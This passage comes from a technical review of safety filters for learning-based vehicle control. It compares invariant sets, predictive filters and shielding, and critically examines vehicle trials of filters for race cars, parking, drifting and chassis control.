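All of these guarantees depend on an invariant set. Barrier functions and reachability describe this set explicitly as the states where h ≥ 0 or V ≥ 0. For a predictive filter, the set consists of the states from which a backup plan exists, and the filter tests membership by searching for such a plan. Schoellig and colleagues describe shielding as a simulation-based variant of the predictive filter. The invariant set for shielding contains the recoverable states. Gatekeeper relies on the same small invariant set at the end of each trajectory.

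For the braking car, the barrier function, reachability, shielding and the predictive filter all give the same set, d ≥ v²/(2a). In harder problems the sets differ in size. Every successful backup simulation is also a feasible plan, so with the same model, horizon and terminal set, the predictive filter accepts every state that shielding does and usually more. An exact reachability calculation finds the largest set, but only for models with few state variables.

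All of these sets still depend on the model, and for the braking car, overestimated grip makes every one of them too large.

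## What vehicle experiments show

The assumptions behind a safety guarantee hold only approximately on a real vehicle, so trials are needed to show how well a filter works in practice. Trials can also show how much a filter reduces speed, progress or learning, which the safety theorems do not cover. Most of the trials below are simulations. The main exception is a trial on a miniature race car, whose predictive filter also has a terminal set.

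### A miniature race car

Tearle and colleagues tested their filter on a 1:28-scale radio-controlled car. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, and a laptop computed a 60-step plan 80 times a second. The track was 0.8 m wide, which is 22.4 m at full scale, or about six motorway lanes, so the car had much more room for its size than it would on an ordinary road.

In one test, a person drove the car with a joystick. At first they drove normally, and the filter's commands stayed close to theirs. Then they deliberately failed to turn into bends and swerved towards the wall. The filter changed both the steering and the throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

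In the other test, a neural network was trained with DAgger to race while the filter was running. Its inputs were the car's state and the curvature of the next 1.5 m of track. The expert, an MPC that maximises progress along the track, labelled the recorded states offline, so it could plan further ahead than in real time.

In the first training episode, the network had learned only from the expert's driving and steered to cut corners, so the filter intervened several times. By the fifth episode, the filter made almost no major interventions, and the car followed a line closer to the expert's. The filter also kept the car on the track as it stopped for retraining.

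The trial shows that a predictive filter can run at 80 Hz on a car with nonlinear tyres while the policy is still learning. It doesn't measure how much safety the filter adds, because Tearle and colleagues plot selected laps without counting track departures or including a comparison run with the filter off. Without the filter, the driver's swerves would probably have made the car hit the wall, but it is less clear what the network's early mistakes would have led to.

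The filter also met few of the theorem's premises exactly. Its track limits and terminal constraint were soft, and invariance held only on stretches of constant curvature. The solver used a real-time iteration scheme, which normally takes one optimisation step per cycle without waiting for the plan to converge. The track limits covered only the front corners of the car, so in a slide the tail could have crossed the edge without violating a constraint. The guarantee therefore cannot fully explain the car's good record. Replanning every 12.5 ms probably helped too, because it corrects small errors quickly.

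### What the unfiltered controller would have done

Trials of other kinds of filter do compare driving with and without the filter. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports 30 runs with an F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing platform. Each run lasted up to 25 s and began inside a verified safe set, so the assumption of a safe start held. The car crashed in every run without a filter, after 36 m on average, but never crashed with a learned reachability filter, covering 187 m on average.

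*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applies a barrier-function filter to a deliberately undertrained driving policy. Without the filter, the policy hit the road boundaries an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times per run in four traffic scenarios, but it had no collisions once the filter was added.

The unfiltered controller was very poor in both tests, which makes the filter's effect easy to see. A policy that drives well and fails only in rare states, as in the three failed runs in Tatari's simulation, is a harder case.

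Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, tested a filter on a much better policy. They simulated an electric car driving at up to 8 m/s and trained the policy by reinforcement learning in five stages, which progressed from speed control on a straight road to steering through bends, then recovery from disturbances, and finally energy saving. Their filter simulates a range of steering rates a short way ahead and applies the admissible one closest to the policy's output.

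From 30 random starts within 1.5 m of the path, the average lateral error was 0.386 m with the filter and 0.387 m without it. Even without the filter, the policy stayed inside its corridor, which extends 4.9 m to either side of the path, in all 30 runs, so the filter had no failures to prevent.

Sabaa and Emam then started the car up to 4.2 m off the path. The filter intervened often, but the car still left the corridor in some runs. They describe the filter as a heuristic, not a safety guarantee.

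One possible cause is the missing terminal condition, as in the example of the braking car with a short plan. But from some of these starts, perhaps no filter could have kept the car in the corridor. Suppose the car is 4.2 m off a straight path at 6 m/s, pointing 0.2 rad outward with its wheels straight. If it steers back at the maximum rate of 0.4 rad/s without braking, it drifts another 0.65 m and just stays inside the corridor. At 7 m/s it drifts 0.71 m and leaves the corridor. Sabaa and Emam do not separate unavoidable violations from those a better filter would have prevented.

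The filter's model also omits tyre slip. When Sabaa and Emam simulated tyre forces and started the car at 8 m/s, both the learned policy and a nonlinear MPC became unstable. A filter without slip in its model would not have predicted this instability.

### A drifting car that broke its filter's limits

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to make a simulated car drift along a curved path, starting at 60 km/h. The car ran in CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator. The policy outputs a reference curvature and an estimate of the road's friction. A predictive filter corrects the curvature, and a separate MPC turns the result into steering and drive force.

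The filter plans ten steps ahead and allows a lateral error of up to 1.5 m. It has no terminal set. Early in training it corrected the policy heavily, but large lateral errors still built up and cut episodes short. An episode was cut short only when the car was more than 5 m off the path, far beyond the filter's limit.

The filter's model is one possible reason. It predicts the lateral error e and the heading error Δψ from

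```
de/dt   = V·sin(Δψ)
dΔψ/dt  = dβ/dt + r − κ·V·cos(Δψ)/(1 − κ·e)
```

where V is the speed, β the sideslip angle (between the car's heading and its direction of travel), r the yaw rate and κ the curvature that the filter chooses. To save computing time, the filter holds V, β and r constant over the whole plan. In this model, a larger κ bends the path away from a car that keeps turning at the same rate. In the simulator, a larger κ makes the car turn more sharply while the road stays where it is. Measured against the fixed road, the predicted effect has the wrong sign. The filter did improve the final driving, so the implementation may differ from the printed equations. But even with the right sign, the filter would leave out the time the car needs to change its yaw rate.

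The table compares how far the predictive filters, the simulation-based filters and the chassis safety layer from the earlier section on predictive filters met the main premises.

| Trial | Vehicle | State limits | End of the plan | Vehicle matches the filter's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tearle and colleagues | physical, 1:28 scale | soft | terminal set, soft | no |
| Zhou and colleagues | simulated | hard | no condition | no |
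| Jun and Joa | simulated | hard | no condition, but the car can stop in one step | yes |
| Sabaa and Emam | simulated | checked for each candidate command | no condition | yes, except in the tests with tyre slip |
| Differentiable chassis layer | simulated | soft, with no lane limit | no condition | no |

### Safe but stalled

A filter can keep a car safe by stopping it permanently. In Jun and Joa's parking simulation, success depended mainly on whether the filter avoided such stops. The car was 1.5 m long and the parking area 30 by 20 m. Four policies, each trained for 200,000 steps, proposed one route each to four parking spaces. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 50.

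| Filter | Wall, 1 s horizon | Wall, 2 s horizon | No wall, 1 s horizon | No wall, 2 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the highest-weighted route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Filters each route separately, then picks one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Combines all routes in one cost (Jun and Joa's) | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

Jun and Joa's filter succeeded in 98 of 100 runs with the shorter horizon and 99 of 100 with the longer one. None of the three filters allowed a collision.

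The filter in the top row keeps the car as close as it can to a single route. If a wall blocks that route, the car has to move further from the route to get round the wall, so within a short plan, stopping near the wall can keep it closest. Removing the wall did not prevent such stops with a 1 s horizon, because other obstacles remained. The filter in the middle row compares the routes but counts only the reward from each within the horizon, so stopping can score higher than a detour whose reward comes later.

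Jun and Joa's filter instead minimises, up to constants and with equal spread for all routes,

```
−log Σ_m  α_m · exp(−d_m / 2)
```

Here α_m is the weight of route m, not the blending weight, and d_m measures how far the plan is from that route. Suppose the preferred route has a weight of 0.8 and another has 0.2. Stopping at the wall gives d = 20 for the preferred route and leaves the car far from the other, so the cost is about 10.2. Following the other route exactly has a cost of −log 0.2 ≈ 1.6, so the filter switches routes without a separate rule. It can still get stuck, because the problem is nonconvex and the solver finds only local solutions. In its one failure with the 2 s horizon, the car stalled near the edge of an obstacle late in the run.

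The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety because the simulated car can stop in a single step. The trial mainly compares how well the car makes progress under each filter.

With realistic brakes, the car would probably still avoid collisions at parking speed. Braking at 6 m/s², it stops from 3 m/s in 0.75 m and 0.5 s, well within both horizons. But from 15 m/s it needs 2.5 s, which is longer than both horizons, so the missing terminal set would matter again.

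The criterion for success was also generous. The car had to come within 1.5 m (about its own length) of a parking space within 50 s, but it did not have to stop there or line up with the space. Computing time was tight. With four routes and a 2 s horizon, each decision took about 80 ms of the 100 ms step on a fast desktop computer.

### When the filter makes driving worse

Stalling is the extreme case of lost performance. In an empty car park, Jun and Joa's combined policy earned an average return of 528. With obstacles and their filter, it earned about a third less: 366 with the wall and 360 without it. Some of this loss comes from the obstacles, which any controller would have to drive round. Without the wall, the filter that followed a single route earned 382, more than Jun and Joa's filter, even though theirs had the best overall success rate.

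Jun and Joa also prove a limit on the loss:

```
J(filtered) ≥ J(policy) − [√2·γ·ε / (1−γ)²] · √δ
```

J is the expected return and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. ε is the most that a single different command can change the expected return. δ is an upper bound, over all states, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered and original command distributions, which measures how much they differ. With γ = 0.99, the term in brackets is about 14,000·ε, so the bound is useful only if the filter changes the commands very little.

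If a filter returns one exact command and the original policy has a continuous distribution over commands, the divergence between the filtered and original policies is infinite. The theorem assumes a finite divergence, so it gives no bound on the loss in this case, and the measured returns are more useful evidence.

The clearest example of a filter harming a policy comes from *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control*. The policy, trained to imitate an MPC, steers all four wheels. The safety layer limits tyre forces and a combination of sideslip and yaw rate. The paper tests four versions in simulated emergency lane changes at 80 to 90 km/h.

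| Version | Largest lateral error | Mean lateral error |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.46 m | 0.12 m |
| Policy with a fixed filter | more than 3 m, manoeuvre not completed | not reported |
| Differentiable filter, no joint training | 1.87 m | 0.50 m |
| Differentiable filter, joint training | 0.34 m | 0.10 m |

Adding a filter to the finished policy, without training the two together, made the car miss its path by metres. The filter has no lane limit, so it can reduce the steering to protect the car's handling even if this sends the car off the road. The largest yaw rate fell from 23.6 degrees per second with the policy alone to 14.1 with the filter, which suggests that the car could no longer turn fast enough. The largest sideslip angle rose from 8.0 to 9.5 degrees, so the filter did not clearly improve the handling either.

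Joint training solved the tracking problem in these tests. But it also added penalties for tracking errors in tight bends, so the improvement over the policy alone may not come from the filter. In a separate test on a slippery surface, the jointly trained car briefly exceeded its handling limits. The paper acknowledges that the slack variables rule out strict invariance. A hard lane limit would have addressed a different failure, the departure from the path.

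### Training with the filter in the loop

It seems sensible to train a policy with a filter if it will drive with one, because the policy can learn how the filter changes its commands and the car is safer during training. *FAITH* (2026) tests this outside driving, on high-dimensional systems that include a simulated humanoid robot. When the policy did not train through the filter, its return fell because it had not adapted to the corrections, and safety got slightly worse.

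For the drifting car, Zhou and colleagues compared the full system with the same planner trained and run without a filter. The filter reduced the mean lateral error by 26% and the mean heading error by 42%. With the filter, average rewards were higher and learning took fewer episodes, but the full training run took 19 hours 15 minutes instead of 16 hours 43 minutes. As training went on, the filter made smaller corrections.

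The filtered policy's lateral error was 64% lower than an MPC planner's on the training track, but only 26 to 30% lower on three new tracks. Zhou and colleagues do not report how the unfiltered policy did on the new tracks, so it is unclear how much of the remaining advantage came from the filter.

A policy can also come to rely on the filter. At one step in the braking-car example, the filter reduces a request for +2 m/s² to −1.10 m/s², and any other request above −1.10 m/s² would produce the same motion. If the reward depends only on that motion, the policy can request full acceleration towards the obstacle, leave the braking to the filter and still earn the highest available reward.

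One remedy is to penalise the difference between the requested and applied commands. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier work on drones by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig that combined filtering with reward penalties and safe resets, and almost eliminated safety violations. The drifting car's reward has no such penalty, yet the corrections to its commands still shrank, so reliance is a risk but not inevitable.

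Imitation learning largely avoids this incentive. In the trial by Tearle and colleagues, the network learned to copy the expert's command in every state the car visited, whatever command the filter had applied, so the filter affected only which states the car reached. But the policy can come to rely on the filter in a different way. If the filter always stops the car from getting too close to the edge, the training data contain few states there. Without the filter, the policy may later reach those states with little training in how to recover.

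Zhou and colleagues suggest removing the filter after enough training to save computing time, but they do not test this. Even a policy that rarely needs correction could fail in the few states where the filter would have corrected it. The saving may also be small, because the MPC that controls the drift would remain, and it takes an average of 48 ms of each 50 ms cycle.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) presents a method for training a racing policy to drive without a safety filter. Training alternates between imitation steps, which make the policy imitate an expert, and safety steps, which move its commands towards those a safety filter would choose. One safety step follows each imitation step at the start of training, and up to eight do later on. To certify a command, the filter simulates applying it and then braking and steering towards the centre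 line. The simulated car must stay at least 2 cm inside the track limits for 15 simulation steps.

The aim is to match the lap times of ordinary imitation learning and the safety of the filtered expert. The final policies drive without the filter from 120 starting points per training seed. This test can show that violations are rare, but the feasibility proof no longer applies because nothing checks that a backup plan exists before the car acts.

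To measure reliance on the filter directly, researchers would have to train policies with and without it, then test each policy with the filter on and off. A search for vehicle trials found no such experiment. The chassis study covers only the policy trained without the filter, and Zhou and colleagues always used the same filter setup in testing as in training.

Some training rules are called safety filters but give no guarantee of this kind. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) trains a racing policy on board the vehicle. If the car's heading differs too much from the reference, the filter ends the attempt, which gives a separate supervisor more time to keep the car from the barriers. The permitted difference grows after each completed lap and shrinks after the car crosses the track boundary. This keeps the policy close to the reference early on and gives it more freedom as it improves. But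 the limit adapts partly in response to boundary violations, and the filter doesn't check whether a safe plan exists.

### Full-size cars

Researchers have tested learned safety filters on full-size cars, but human drivers supplied the commands. Dallas and colleagues used a filter to keep a driver on an oval track, and Sahin and colleagues used one to keep a professional driver inside a corridor on a closed test area. Both filters were based on reachability, so neither experiment tested a predictive filter with a terminal set. In their Volvo test, Batkovic and colleagues used a predictive controller with a safe set to drive a full-size car on a closed track, with simulated pedestrians and no learned policy.

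A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no trial of a full-size car on public roads with a published terminal set. The search did not cover company reports or news, so such a trial may exist.

Driving on public roads would test the premises that existing trials simplify or leave out, because grip would change without warning, curvature would vary within a single plan, and other people would not always behave as forecast. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one drive in 1,000 ends in a violation, a team would need about 3,000 independent drives without one. If the team also published the terminal set, the assumed range of grip and every use of slack, other engineers could check how often the premises held on those drives.
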